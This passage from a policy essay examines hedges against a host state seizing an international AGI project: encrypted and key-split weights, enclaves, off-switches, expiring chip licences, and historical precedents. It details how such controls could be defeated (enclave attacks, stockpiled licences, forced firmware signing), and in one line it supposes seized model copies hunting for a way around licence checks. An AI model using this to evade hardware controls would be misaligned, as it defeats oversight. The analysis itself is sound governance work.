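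Another option is to keep the weights hidden even while the model runs. In secure multi-party computation, each country's machines work on shares like those above and exchange messages when a step requires it. In homomorphic encryption, a machine does arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Neither method requires a complete unencrypted copy of the weights while the model runs, so a host that seized its own machines would not get the model. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of ways to assure customers about AI services, rates these guarantees as the strongest it covers.

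They are also extremely slow. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 such systems and projects how four of them would perform with larger models. An ordinary server running a model with 70 billion weights produces a token (a word or part of one) in tens of milliseconds.

| System | Time per token, 7–13 billion weights (published) | 70 billion (projected) | 405 billion (projected) |
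|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA: two parties, plus a dealer who prepares keys | 23–38 seconds | 2 minutes, plus 1.4 terabytes of keys per query | 6 minutes, plus 4.9 terabytes |
| PUMA: three parties holding shares | 3 minutes | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| BumbleBee: two parties, combining both methods | 14 minutes | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |
| NEXUS: homomorphic encryption, 32 queries at once | 52 seconds | 8 minutes | 44 minutes |

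At 27 minutes per token, a 500-token answer would take more than nine days. The largest model in the review to run under full conventional protection has 13 billion weights. That record dates from 2024, and leading models are now nearly a hundred times as big.

PUMA is probably the closest to what a group of countries would need, because no one party has all the weights. Many of the other systems hide the weights from the customer but leave them unencrypted with the company that runs the model. Recent speed records can also mislead, because they come from systems that don't protect the weights by default. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) processed a 128-token prompt with an 8-billion-weight model in 25.3 seconds on eight Nvidia H100 chips, and *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran the same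 model on a single H100. Both encrypt the prompt but leave the weights readable. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) beat SIGMA by a factor of 1.24 to 1.5, but it treats the weights as public by default. At 70 billion weights, the gap between hidden and ordinary computation is a factor of a thousand to a hundred thousand.

That leaves secure enclaves, protected areas of a chip that decrypt and process data while hiding it from the machine's operator. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites benchmarks in which they slow the work by less than 7%. A project that wants to serve customers would therefore have to split the key and trust enclaves with the whole model while it runs.

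### Where a complete unencrypted copy exists

| Stage | Where the weights are | Is there a complete unencrypted copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | In the memory of thousands of chips, with regular backups on disk | Yes, in memory; also on disk, unless the chips encrypt what leaves them |
| Encryption | On the project's own machines | Yes, until the project deletes the originals |
| Storage | On drives in any number of countries | No |
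| Release of the key | Still encrypted, while enclaves wait for the key | No |
| Running | In the protected memory of the chips | Yes, inside the enclaves |

During training, the chips need the weights unencrypted, and the project saves backups in case a machine fails. On ordinary chips, a host could copy a backup before there was any key to split.

A proposed safeguard called "model locking" would close this gap by making chips encrypt any weights that leave them. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe a version in which an oversight body controls the decryption keys and several parties might have to approve a release together. They cite an estimate that this needs one to five years of research, since chipmakers would have to add secure processors. They also warn that it would not stop a developer from misusing the model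 on its own authorised chips. It would not stop a government that had taken over the developer from doing so either.

After training, the project encrypts the weights with a new random key (the file key) and deletes the unencrypted originals. The other founders have to trust that it has deleted every unencrypted copy. The project could split the file key directly, but it would have to send out new shares for every model. The June 2026 directive against Anthropic suggests that a host could forbid sending either weights or keys abroad.

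It would be safer for the founders to create one long-lived joint key before the first model exists. This key has a public half, which anyone can use to encrypt, and a private half that exists only as shares. The project encrypts each new file key with the public half, so no new secret has to cross a border. The encrypted weights still have to cross one, and the project should send copies abroad as soon as the weights are encrypted.

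Key splitting works best for stored weights. An encrypted copy can stay in an unfriendly country for years, and if the owner of a data embassy turned against the project, it could not use the copy there on its own. The project can make as many backups as it likes without giving anyone the model.

To start the model, an enclave has to prove what program it is running. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program, signs it with a secret key from the chip's manufacturer, and sends it to the holders, who compare it with the fingerprint of a program that their own experts have checked. If the two match, six holders each apply their share to the encrypted file key and send the enclave a partial result that only it can read. The enclave combines these results to recover the file key and decrypts the weights.

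The weights are then unencrypted in the chips' memory, and the shares give their holders no further control until the machines restart. (Stopping machines that are already running is a separate hedge.) Machines in a large data centre fail and restart all the time, so six governments could hardly approve each restart by hand. They would more likely approve a program and a list of chips once, then let automatic systems handle later requests. A host would then only have to deceive or take over those systems.

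Researchers need to inspect and adjust the weights, and a program that lets them do so might also let them copy the weights out. The key holders would have to either check every program the researchers run, which would be slow, or trust the staff on site.

### When the host has the machines

Enclaves protect data well against a dishonest cloud employee or a hacker who has taken over the operating system. A government that has seized the building has the machines, laboratories and plenty of time, and most enclaves were not designed to resist such an attacker. In 2025 academic researchers defeated protections on current Intel and AMD server processors by attaching inexpensive equipment to the machines. Both companies replied that they do not promise their products will stop physical attacks.

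*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* lists countermeasures such as packaging that shows signs of tampering and enclosures that erase a chip's secrets when someone opens them. There was little evidence in 2024 that these worked in practice. AI chips are especially hard to enclose because they need powerful cooling and fast connections to one another. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a tamper-proof box containing the chip and a second processor that supervises it, but nobody has built one ready for use, and the research would take several years.

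In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) expects enclaves for running commercial models to need another two or three years of integration work. The components are already on sale, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has documented running its models this way. A very large model also needs an enclave that covers dozens of chips. Nvidia's first version, on the H100, mostly protected one chip at a time, and in January 2026 the company announced one that covers a whole rack of 72. Better products may still not be enough to stop a state. Ansari tested twenty ways of governing models in use against various adversaries and rated none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the machines itself.

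The chip manufacturers are another weakness. Nvidia, Intel and AMD are American companies, and the holders rely on them to vouch that a chip is genuine. If the US government made one of them vouch for a fake enclave, the holders would help decrypt the weights for a machine that saved them to disk.

Enclaves don't protect a copy that has already left them, as *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) points out. Some researchers have tried to lock the model itself by training it to work properly only on inputs transformed with a secret key. With existing schemes, even modest further training can remove this protection, and a government that had stolen the model could presumably do such training on purpose.

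The weakness of enclaves matters for MacAskill's plan because half of the compute would be in the United States. If the US government seized those data centres while they were running the model, it would have machines with decrypted weights inside and might not need anyone else's share of the key. The project could keep its newest model out of the country, but then half of its chips could neither train nor run that model.

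### Testing the two-thirds rule

In Forethought's summary, each founder would hold a "part", which could be part of the encrypted file or part of the key. Splitting the key is better because every founder can then keep a complete encrypted backup. The draft treaty contains no clause about keys, so it would leave this and every other detail to later negotiation.

With nine founders and a threshold of six, the United States needs shares from five of the other eight to decrypt the weights. Any four founders can block decryption by withholding their shares, because the other five would be one share short. The four chip-industry founders (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) could do this on their own.

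Of the 84 possible groups of six founders, 28 leave out the United States. If the United States seized the project, any six of the other founders could therefore decrypt a backup held abroad and continue without retraining the model.

Under the voting rules, however, the United States can block any major decision, including deployment, because it holds 52% of the votes. Six founders could therefore decrypt a model but could not lawfully approve its use. The treaty would need a clause removing the vote of any member that seizes the project.

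An American negotiator would notice that the United States was paying for 52% of the project but getting only one ninth of the key shares. One compromise would be to encrypt the file key twice, once with a key that only the United States holds and once with a key that needs five of the other eight founders to use it. Neither side could then decrypt a stored model without the other.

If a seizure followed, though, both sides might have to retrain, and the side with more chips would finish first. In the earlier example, where the United States ends up with 200 units and the others with 100, retraining would take the United States six weeks and the others three months. The rule would therefore favour the United States, even though it looks even-handed.

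### The chance of collecting five more shares

A higher threshold makes it harder for the United States to collect enough shares, but it also makes it more likely that the project will be locked out by accident. Suppose that each founder is available with probability 0.9. The rest of the time it may have lost its share, or its government may be unable to agree on anything. The chance that at least six of the nine are available is

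84 × 0.9⁶ × 0.1³ + 36 × 0.9⁷ × 0.1² + 9 × 0.9⁸ × 0.1 + 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.992.

Suppose also that each of the other eight would yield to American pressure with probability 0.2, independently of the rest. The chance that the United States gets five or more of their shares is

56 × 0.2⁵ × 0.8³ + 28 × 0.2⁶ × 0.8² + 8 × 0.2⁷ × 0.8 + 0.2⁸ ≈ 0.010.

So the project could decrypt its weights about 99.2% of the time, and American pressure would succeed about 1% of the time. Those odds are attractive, but the second figure depends heavily on the assumption of independence.

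Seven of the eight countries have defence treaties with the United States, and all eight depend on American chips, cloud companies and access to dollars, so a threat that worked on one would probably work on several.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that Washington threatens something they all need. If it does, each founder yields with probability 0.8, and if it doesn't, with probability 0.05. Each founder's overall chance of yielding is still 20% (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.2), but the chance that the United States gets at least five shares rises from 1% to 19%.

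| Threshold | Enough of the nine are available | Enough of the other eight are available, without the US | US gets enough shares, if founders yield independently | US gets enough shares, if they face a shared threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 5.6% | 20% |
| 6 | 99.2% | 96.2% | 1.0% | 19% |
| 7 | 94.7% | 81.3% | 0.1% | 16% |
| 8 | 77.5% | 43.0% | Under 0.01% | 10% |
| 9 | 38.7% | 0% | Under 0.001% | 3% |

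The probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 are invented, but the pattern would be similar with other values. When the founders face the same threat, raising the threshold from six to eight cuts the risk only from 19% to 10%, and the project would then be locked out more than a fifth of the time.

Choosing different holders would probably help more. Brazil, India and Switzerland could each hold a share without being founders, and a threat to withdraw American troops would not sway them. However, the United States might object that six such countries could decrypt the model without it, and these countries' security services might be less able to protect a share from spies.

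Spying can also link the founders' risks, since the United States does not need a government to hand over its share if it can steal it. If all nine founders kept their shares in the same make of secure device, one flaw could expose them all. Renewing the shares every few weeks would limit the damage from occasional thefts, but not from a flaw that let a spy read six shares at once.

### The shared key to the internet's root zone

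Since 2010, a shared key has protected the internet's root zone, the top-level list that computers use to find .com, .fr and every other ending. A digital signature lets computers check that the list is genuine. ICANN, a Californian nonprofit that coordinates internet names, keeps the signing key in tamper-resistant devices at sites in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia.

Volunteers from many countries help control the signing key. Each site has seven officers, and at least three of them normally have to take part before staff can activate a device. They do this about four times a year, in a ceremony that anyone can watch online. Seven other people hold shares of a key to the encrypted backups, and any five of them could help restore the signing key after a disaster. The first seven shareholders came from Britain, Burkina Faso, Canada, China, the Czech Republic, Trinidad and Tobago,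 and the United States.

The system has worked for sixteen years, and ICANN replaced the signing key in 2018 without much disruption. Its failures have been mundane. In February 2020 a faulty safe delayed a ceremony until a locksmith drilled it open. That April, when the pandemic stopped people from travelling, several officers mailed their keys to ICANN and watched by video. Staff then produced nine months' worth of signatures at once. This was sensible in an emergency, but for a while the people at one site had everything they needed to sign. Staff at an AI project would be tempted to take similar shortcuts if key holders were slow to respond.

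Both sites are in the United States. The officers' keys open deposit boxes at the sites, which hold the smartcards that activate the devices. The backups are stored there too, so the foreign holders of the recovery shares can't use their shares without American cooperation. The US government could seize the devices, cards and backups without leaving the country. The ceremony therefore protects the key much better against a dishonest employee than against the host state.

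Other countries can accept this because they would notice a false signature, and network operators could then stop trusting the old key and adopt a new one. But if a government decrypted an AI model, other countries might never find out, and replacing the key afterwards would not stop that government from using the model. An AI project that copied the ceremony should at least keep most of the key shares, and several encrypted copies of the weights, outside the host state.

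### Training the model again

Splitting the keys protects the existing weights, but a host state that can't decrypt them may be able to train a replacement. The project's engineers know how they trained the model. The project could encrypt the training code and data too, but its staff would need them unencrypted for their daily work.

The host with 50 units in the worked example might need much less than six months to retrain the current model. If it had an unencrypted backup from four fifths of the way through training, the rest would take about five weeks. Better methods would also shorten retraining. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about two thirds each year. At that rate, the host would need two months if it started from scratch a year after the original training.

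The host could also imitate the locked model without decrypting it. If the host's agencies had been ordinary customers, they would have a large collection of the model's answers, which engineers could use to train a new model. The new model would probably be worse than the original but might still be useful.

All of this assumes the host has engineers willing to do the work. If many of them left, a country with a large AI industry could hire replacements from other companies, or use those companies' models to do part of the engineering. MacAskill's treaty would restrict new frontier training outside the project but would not take away the models American companies already had.

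## Shared off-switches and dual keys

Keeping the weights encrypted doesn't stop a host state from using a project's chips to train a replacement model. Partner governments could prevent that if they could shut down the chips. "Off-switch" and "kill switch" can refer to several ways of doing this, which give very different results once the host has cut the network cables.

### Three designs and a cut cable

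A command switch stops a data centre when someone abroad orders it to. The switch's holders sign a stop order with a secret key and send it over the network. A controller in the data centre checks the signature, then cuts power to the chips or erases the keys they need to decrypt the weights. This can take seconds, but it only works if the order arrives. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) points out that a chip's owner controls what information reaches it and can therefore block any stop signal. A host that unplugs the network link before the order arrives keeps the machines running.

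A command switch can still work against someone who hasn't thought to cut the connection that carries the command. In 2022 Russian soldiers took nearly $5 million worth of John Deere farm machinery from a dealer in Melitopol, in occupied Ukraine, and moved some of it to Chechnya. CNN reported that they could not use it because someone had locked it remotely. A government planning to seize an AI project would have technicians who knew how to disconnect the switch.

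A dual key requires two parties to act before anything runs. In an AI data centre, the operator would submit a job, such as a training run, a partner government would approve it, and the chips would check both signatures before starting. If the host government cuts the network link to the partner, it can't start new jobs. Jobs that both parties have already approved would continue, though, and a training run might have three months left. The partner could avoid relying on the network by keeping an officer with a key in the building, but the host's police could then arrest the officer and take the key.

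With an expiring licence, the chips stop unless somebody abroad keeps renewing their permission to run. In Petrie's design (*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, 2024), each licence is a small file containing a chip's identity number, a serial number, an allowance of work and the licensing authority's signature. When the chip starts, it checks that the signature is genuine, that the licence is for this chip, and that the serial number is higher than any it has used before. It then records the serial number and counts down the allowance as it works. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip halts unless it has another licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes a milder version, in which the chip continues at reduced capacity.

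If the host cuts the link, licensed machines run until their licences expire and then stop, even if the partners can't get a message through. For this reason, Petrie and colleagues consider an expiring licence the only reliable kind of remote off-switch.

Licences measured in clock cycles can also be stockpiled. Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, just under a week for a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second, but has no expiry date. If the project had saved four unused licences for each chip, a state that seized the project could run the chips for about four extra weeks, whenever it wanted. Petrie proposes making chips prove that they have used their old licences before the authority issues new ones. Putting a date on each licence and a tamper-proof clock in each chip would be more direct.

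### Licences of one, seven and thirty days

A short licence leaves a seizing state little time, but it also makes accidental shutdowns more likely. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the host seizes 50 of the project's 100 units of compute and has the weights. It can either run half a million copies of the current model or train the next one in twelve months. A well-timed seizure would come just after a renewal and give the host the whole term.

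Suppose also that the project renews each licence when half of the term is left, so the machines stop if a renewal is late by more than half a term. Renewals could be late because software fails, a ship's anchor cuts a cable or two governments quarrel. Say that they are more than 12 hours late twice a year, more than three and a half days late once in four years, and more than 15 days late once in fifty years. (These frequencies are invented.)

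| Licence term | Share of the next model the host could train | Or work it could get from the current model | Accidental shutdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.3% | 1,400 years of work by one copy | Two a year |
| 7 days | 1.9% | 9,600 years | One in 4 years |
| 30 days | 8.2% | 41,000 years | One in 50 years |

Even a 30-day licence stops the host long before it can finish training, but it is much less effective at stopping the host from using the model it already has. Half a million copies of that model could do a lot in a month, including looking for a way around the licence check.

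To choose between the terms, suppose there is a 2% chance of seizure each year and that each accidental shutdown lasts two days. Let k be the number of days of shutdown that would do as much harm as one day of the model in the host's hands. The expected yearly cost, in days of shutdown, is then:

- 4 + 0.02k for a one-day licence;
- 0.5 + 0.14k for a seven-day licence;
- 0.04 + 0.6k for a thirty-day licence.

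The thirty-day licence is best if k is below 1, the seven-day licence if k is between 1 and about 29, and the one-day licence if k is higher. For today's commercial models, the seven-day licence seems reasonable. For AI that could give its owner a decisive military advantage, k could easily be in the hundreds, and the project should probably accept two shutdowns a year.

It could also make the shutdowns less harmful. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip with a lapsed licence could fall back on a fixed list of permitted uses, such as working in a small cluster or running one approved model. If that reduced the harm from an accident to a tenth, the one-day licence would be best for any k above about 3. The host would also keep the permitted uses after a seizure, so the approved model should be an old one that the partners don't mind it having.

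Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give one and three months as examples of how long a chip's rules might last before the chip needs an update. Those periods would suit a treaty that requires everyone to install the latest rules, but they would be too long to protect a very capable model from its host.

### American nuclear weapons in Europe

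From 1959 to 1963 the Royal Air Force (RAF) operated 60 American Thor missiles at 20 air stations in Britain. American law required the United States to keep custody of the warheads. If the warheads had all been stored at one base, preparing the missiles would have taken up to 57 hours, so the two governments agreed on a dual key. An RAF officer's key started the missile, and an American officer's key armed the warhead. This arrangement cut the preparation time to 15 minutes.

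Under the rules, neither Britain nor the United States could fire a Thor missile alone. But the missiles were on British stations full of British servicemen, who could have overpowered the American officer and taken his key, so the arrangement relied on Britain not wanting to.

Members of the US Congress worried about less stable allies, and some of them toured NATO bases in November and December 1960. At a closed hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), its chairman, Chet Holifield, recalled that the Americans had "just a token custody" of their weapons, which were for practical purposes in allied hands. During the tour, Harold Agnew, a physicist advising the committee, had suggested an electronic lock with a master control held by Americans. Agnew wanted to guard against a government seizing the weapons, or what Holifield called a "Colonel's Revolt".

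President Kennedy stopped sending more nuclear weapons to NATO allies until there was a plan for such locks, according to the National Security Archive. On 6 June 1962 he ordered them for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those assigned to American forces (White House, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, 1962). Many of the warheads would now need a numerical code before use. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2004) lists terrorists, enemy countries and rogue American troops among the threats these locks guard against, but says the original reason for them was concern about America's allies.

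A week earlier, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had told him that the locks would probably stop a mentally ill individual and would deter soldiers from using a weapon without permission. But they could not guarantee that a weapon would be useless to a foreign power that had seized it and had time to work on it. For that, the weapon would have to destroy itself when somebody tried to bypass the lock. Later American locks could disable the weapon after several wrong codes.

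The generals mainly feared being locked out of their weapons. Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that American forces might find their weapons "inoperative" if an explosion destroyed a headquarters or communications failed. The worry was reasonable, since the committee had found a base that relied on local commercial telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris.

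People who fear being locked out may also weaken the lock. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, said that the US Air Force had set the codes for its domestic Minuteman missiles to eight zeros and kept them that way until 1977. The Air Force told Congress that it had never used such a code to enable a missile, which doesn't quite contradict him. Staff at an AI project whose licences kept lapsing might similarly keep a year's supply of licences on site.

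In July 2016 the Turkish government cut off mains electricity to Incirlik, a base in southern Turkey where outside experts believed about 50 American nuclear bombs were kept in vaults. Part of the Turkish army had attempted a coup on 15 July, and rebel pilots had refuelled from tanker aircraft based there. The government also closed the airspace over the base and arrested its Turkish commander. The Americans there ran on generators until the power came back on 22 July.

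Nobody tried to take the bombs, but the power cut would not have unlocked them if somebody had, because a coded lock stays shut until it gets the code. A chip with an expiring licence has the same advantage, because it stops working unless the licence is renewed.

Incirlik also shows that the host can shut a project down by cutting off its power. Generators kept the air base running for six days, but a large data centre uses far more power and typically stores only a day or two of fuel. None of the designs here helps partners who fear that the host will stop the project rather than take it over.

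### Centrifuges and chipmaking machines

In 2006 Geoffrey Forden, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and John Thomson, a retired British diplomat, proposed that an international company own and run a uranium enrichment plant in Iran. They hoped Iran would accept this in place of a purely national programme. To discourage Iran from taking over the plant, they suggested fitting the centrifuges with mechanisms that would disable them if it tried. Centrifuges suit this because their rotors spin faster than sound and break if the speed changes in the wrong way.

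Governments never agreed on such a plant, so the mechanism was never built. But the Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, showed that software could wreck centrifuges. In 2009 and 2010 it changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's own plant at Natanz and probably broke about 1,000 of them. Iran replaced them within months because it had the factories and the designs. A self-disabling plant would have delayed Iran for about as long as it took to build another.

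A similar switch reportedly exists at TSMC's factories in Taiwan. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that TSMC and its Dutch supplier ASML could remotely disable ASML's most advanced machines if China invaded. ASML had reassured Dutch officials that this was possible. Nobody has tried it in a real seizure, and an invasion might well cut the island's internet cables before anyone sent the command.

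The machines would probably still stop after a while, because they need frequent maintenance, spare parts and software updates from ASML, but no one knows how long they would run without this support. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that nobody could take control of the company by force, because its factories depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States.

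### What exists for AI chips

The most developed design for AI is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, a version of the tamper-proof box with a supervising processor mentioned earlier. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, all data entering or leaving the enclosure passes through this guarantee processor, which can encrypt it, check it against a set of rules and block the chip from operating. Opening the enclosure erases the chip's secret keys, and could also blow microscopic fuses that permanently ruin the chip. The designers deliberately left out any way to trigger this remotely.

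Several governments could control the rules together. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) includes a short piece of code that checks whether enough different signers have provided valid signatures. It also notes that voluntary updates are not enough to enforce new rules, because an operator could choose not to install them. The rules therefore have to expire. In the basic version that Aarne and Petrie recommend, all of the approving states must sign a change of rules, but a smaller number of them can extend the existing rules.

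This was only a design in 2025, and Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, still treated it as a proposal in April 2026.

Some of the parts already exist. Nvidia's H100, on sale since 2022, checks that its firmware (the chip's basic software) comes from Nvidia, and it can block old versions. Petrie estimated in 2024 that these features might be enough to add licences to chips already in use within a year, while a version with better physical protection would take two to four years. He thought licensing would probably be simpler than the limit on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia built into some graphics cards in 2021. That limit is not an encouraging precedent, because within weeks Nvidia accidentally released software that removed it from one model.

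American politicians have been more interested in where chips are. In May 2025 Representative Bill Foster said he wanted chips that would not start unless licensed under US export rules. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced that month and Foster backed in the House, was less ambitious. As introduced, it would require that, within six months of the bill becoming law, export-controlled AI chips have a way to verify their location. The Trump administration's AI plan in July also recommended exploring location checks.

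A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted computer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. The check can detect smuggled chips, but not chips that a host seizes inside their data centre, because those haven't moved. It works as an off-switch only if the chips lock when they can't reach the trusted computer and the host doesn't control that computer.

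In August 2025, a few days after Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors, its chief security officer wrote that its chips had no kill switches and should not have any. In December the company announced optional software that lets customers monitor their chips, including their location, and said the software could not turn them off. Location checks are now available as a voluntary service, but no AI chip on sale appears to need permission from several governments to run.

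### Copied weights and other chips

An off-switch stops machines but doesn't recover the weights. A host that has copied the weights can run them on other chips, and the United States has plenty. In the earlier example of MacAskill's plan, if the partners disabled the 50 project units on American soil, the United States would still have 150 units to their 100.

The switch would be more useful combined with model locking, which Petrie and colleagues include in their design. The host would then have to break into an enclosure before it could use its own chips, but only once, since one decrypted copy of the model is enough. The switch helps most where the host has few other chips, as would be true in most of the nine countries.

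The host could also replace the chips it can't use. This could take years for a country without a chip industry if foreign suppliers refused to sell. It would be easier for the United States, where TSMC had begun making Nvidia's newest chips in Arizona by October 2025, although it still had to send them to Taiwan for packaging. Even in the United States, replacing tens of thousands of chips would take months, and the seized model might no longer be the best by then.

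Unlocking the seized chips might be quicker. Petrie thinks physical attacks could need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. A firmware flaw is more dangerous, because finding one could unlock all the chips.

### Extortion by a holder

A government with an off-switch could threaten to use it unless it gets cheaper access to the model, more votes, or something unrelated to AI. Forethought's summary of MacAskill's plan doesn't specify how many of the nine founders must agree before anyone uses the switches.

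The risk of misuse depends heavily on how many founders it takes to stop the data centre. Suppose that each of the eight founders other than the host has a 2% chance a year of misusing its switch. If any one of them can stop the data centre alone, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15% a year. If a licence needs signatures from five of the eight, four would have to refuse before the machines stopped. The chance of that is about one in 100,000 if they decide independently. Real governments influence one another, so the true figure would be higher, but requiring four refusals still makes extortion much harder.

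Under the same rule, the host needs to persuade five partners to keep its machines running after a seizure. The host shouldn't have a signature for data centres on its territory, since it would always vote to renew.

Aarne and Petrie consider a worse kind of blackmail, in which a state secretly finds a way to free its own chips and then refuses to sign for everybody else's. Letting a majority extend the existing rules would prevent this, but if a single state could extend them, it could publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for some of its own data centres. They also note that some people might welcome a veto because it would give weaker states a way to demand more safety or a share of the benefits.

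### Who controls the chip?

An AI chip accepts any firmware that carries its manufacturer's signature. The US government could therefore order Nvidia to sign a version without the licence check. It could then install that version in the seized data centres and ignore the partners. This is a serious problem for a hedge against American seizure.

Other host states fear that the United States itself would use the switch. Pakistan worried that American locks for its nuclear weapons might contain a hidden kill switch, though the United States decided that it could not legally provide them anyway. A British or Japanese data centre full of licensed American chips would be similarly exposed to an American shutdown.

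Aarne and Petrie suggest that countries could develop the guarantee processor together and publish the design, so that each had to justify its choices to the others. If they didn't trust one another enough for that, two blocs could each supply a processor, and the chip would lock unless both gave the same output. Aarne and Petrie also suggest that inspectors could take apart a random sample of finished chips. Checking one in a thousand would give a 63% chance of catching at least one chip from a doctored batch of 1,000.

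In MacAskill's project, Japan or South Korea could make the second processor, since both have advanced chip industries. The American government could then no longer unlock the chips just by ordering Nvidia to do it. But Nvidia would have to agree to build such a chip, and the government could forbid that.

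## Whether host states would accept these limits

The American government could forbid Nvidia to build the chip, and most of the other hedges also need the consent of the state they are meant to restrain. A state has less reason to agree to a hedge that would bind it more tightly in a crisis.

Suppose a leading state would gain 30, in units of whatever its government values, by joining a shared project instead of running its own. It thinks there is a one in ten chance that it will someday want to seize the project, and that a seizure would then be worth 200. The state would lose 20 on average by accepting a hedge that always worked, so it would join. If a seizure would be worth 400, it would lose 40 on average with the same hedge, and it would refuse. It might still accept a hedge that worked half the time, but its partners would then have half the protection against a state with much more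 reason to seize the project.

These numbers are invented. In practice, a deal would depend on what the partners could add to the 30, perhaps in chips or money, and on how likely the government thought it was to ever want to break the agreement.

Some governments also want to bind their successors. The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik found that in the negotiations that produced the European Convention on Human Rights in 1950, new democracies such as Italy and West Germany favoured enforceable obligations, while Britain and the Scandinavian countries resisted them. The new democracies had more to fear from a future government at home. A president worried about what a successor might do with AGI would have a similar reason to sign.

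### Why the United States might join

The United States would have the most to give up, but MacAskill argues in Forethought's note that it might join anyway, partly because other countries would share the cost. A shared project would also reassure foreign researchers, who might become reluctant to help build AGI if they thought the United States would end up dominating their countries. Some American researchers who would refuse to work for a purely national government project might join an international one and accept its strict security. The chip-industry countries would give the project priority for the newest chips, expand production and stop supplying countries that broke the rules.

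MacAskill also lists threats that other countries could make. The Netherlands could withhold its chipmaking machines or sell them to China. Governments could forbid their citizens to work on American projects, close their markets to American AI products, or buy up chips and build a rival project, an "Airbus for AGI". The most extreme threats he mentions are cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and war. He admits that many of these threats seem unlikely today, but he thinks governments would behave differently if they believed another country was about to develop AGI and leave them powerless. Because the United States would still control most decisions under his plan, he thinks the threats might not need to be very credible. He proposes that a small group of democracies first form a coalition and then negotiate with the United States together.

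Cost sharing is a weaker reason for the United States to accept these limits than it appears. The United States would pay only 52% of each training run, but the runs would be at least three times as large. If American companies would have spent $200 billion on a run, one three times as large would cost $600 billion, and the American share would be $312 billion. The United States would get a better model but would not save money. Private investors also pay for most American AI development now, so the government has little cost to share.

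Chips are a better argument, because no country makes advanced ones alone. But the United States can get some of the same benefits without sharing control of its models. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a partnership on AI supply chains. Australia, Britain, Japan and South Korea, all on MacAskill's list of founders, signed the first declaration. At the second summit, in June 2026, US official Jacob Helberg urged governments to form partnerships among free-market economies rather than try to build every layer of the technology at home, according to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

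The allies' threats would also be risky to carry out. ASML's most advanced machines need light sources from its factory in San Diego, so a Dutch ban on sales to the United States could quickly stop Dutch production too. And a government that relies on American troops would find it hard to threaten to equip China.

MacAskill's case also depends on what American leaders believe about AI. If they expect it to be about as important as electricity or the internet, they have little reason to set up something as unusual as a joint project, although they would seem to lose little by agreeing to the hedges. If they expect an intelligence explosion, in which algorithms might become 100,000 times as efficient within a year, they would be willing to give up much more. MacAskill thinks a joint project is more likely if leaders expect an intelligence explosion, but that they are more likely to expect the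 smaller change.

Sole control would also look most valuable in the second situation. In the example above, the 30 and the 200 would both rise, and it isn't clear which would rise faster. MacAskill's remaining inducement is that outside checks would make it harder for any one actor to abuse its power. That would benefit the American public more than the president, who would have to negotiate the treaty and normally get two thirds of the Senate to approve it.

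### What the United States accepted in Intelsat

MacAskill prefers Intelsat as a model because the United States led the world in communications satellites and still agreed to share ownership. Under the first agreements, signed in August 1964, the American company Comsat owned 61% and managed the system. Its share would shrink as other countries joined, but not below 50.6%. On important matters, Comsat needed the support of partners with at least another 12.5% of the votes. That is close to the 14.7 percentage points the United States would need to reach two thirds in MacAskill's plan.

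The partners later got better terms. Permanent agreements that took effect in February 1973 capped any member's vote at 40% and phased out Comsat's management of the system over six years. By the mid-1980s the American share was around a quarter.

The United States, a leading power, accepted limits and then tighter ones, but it risked little by doing so. It could not have run an international service without foreign partners, because a satellite call needs a ground station at each end. Its armed forces had their own satellites, and the permanent agreement exempted systems built solely for national security.

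The United States also controlled the rockets. When France and West Germany built their own communications satellite, Symphonie, the United States agreed to launch it in 1974 only if they did not use it commercially. Ten years later, President Reagan decided that private American satellite companies should be able to compete with Intelsat, which the United States had until then protected from such competition.

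An AI model is useful to its owner even if nobody else has one. MacAskill's project would be more like an Intelsat that also ran America's spy satellites.

His draft treaty copies Intelsat's two stages. The founders would sign an interim agreement, then settle permanent terms within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The delay helped Intelsat's partners because they became a larger part of the system as their traffic grew, but in an AGI project it could help the United States, which by then might no longer need foreign engineers.

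### Why the Baruch Plan failed

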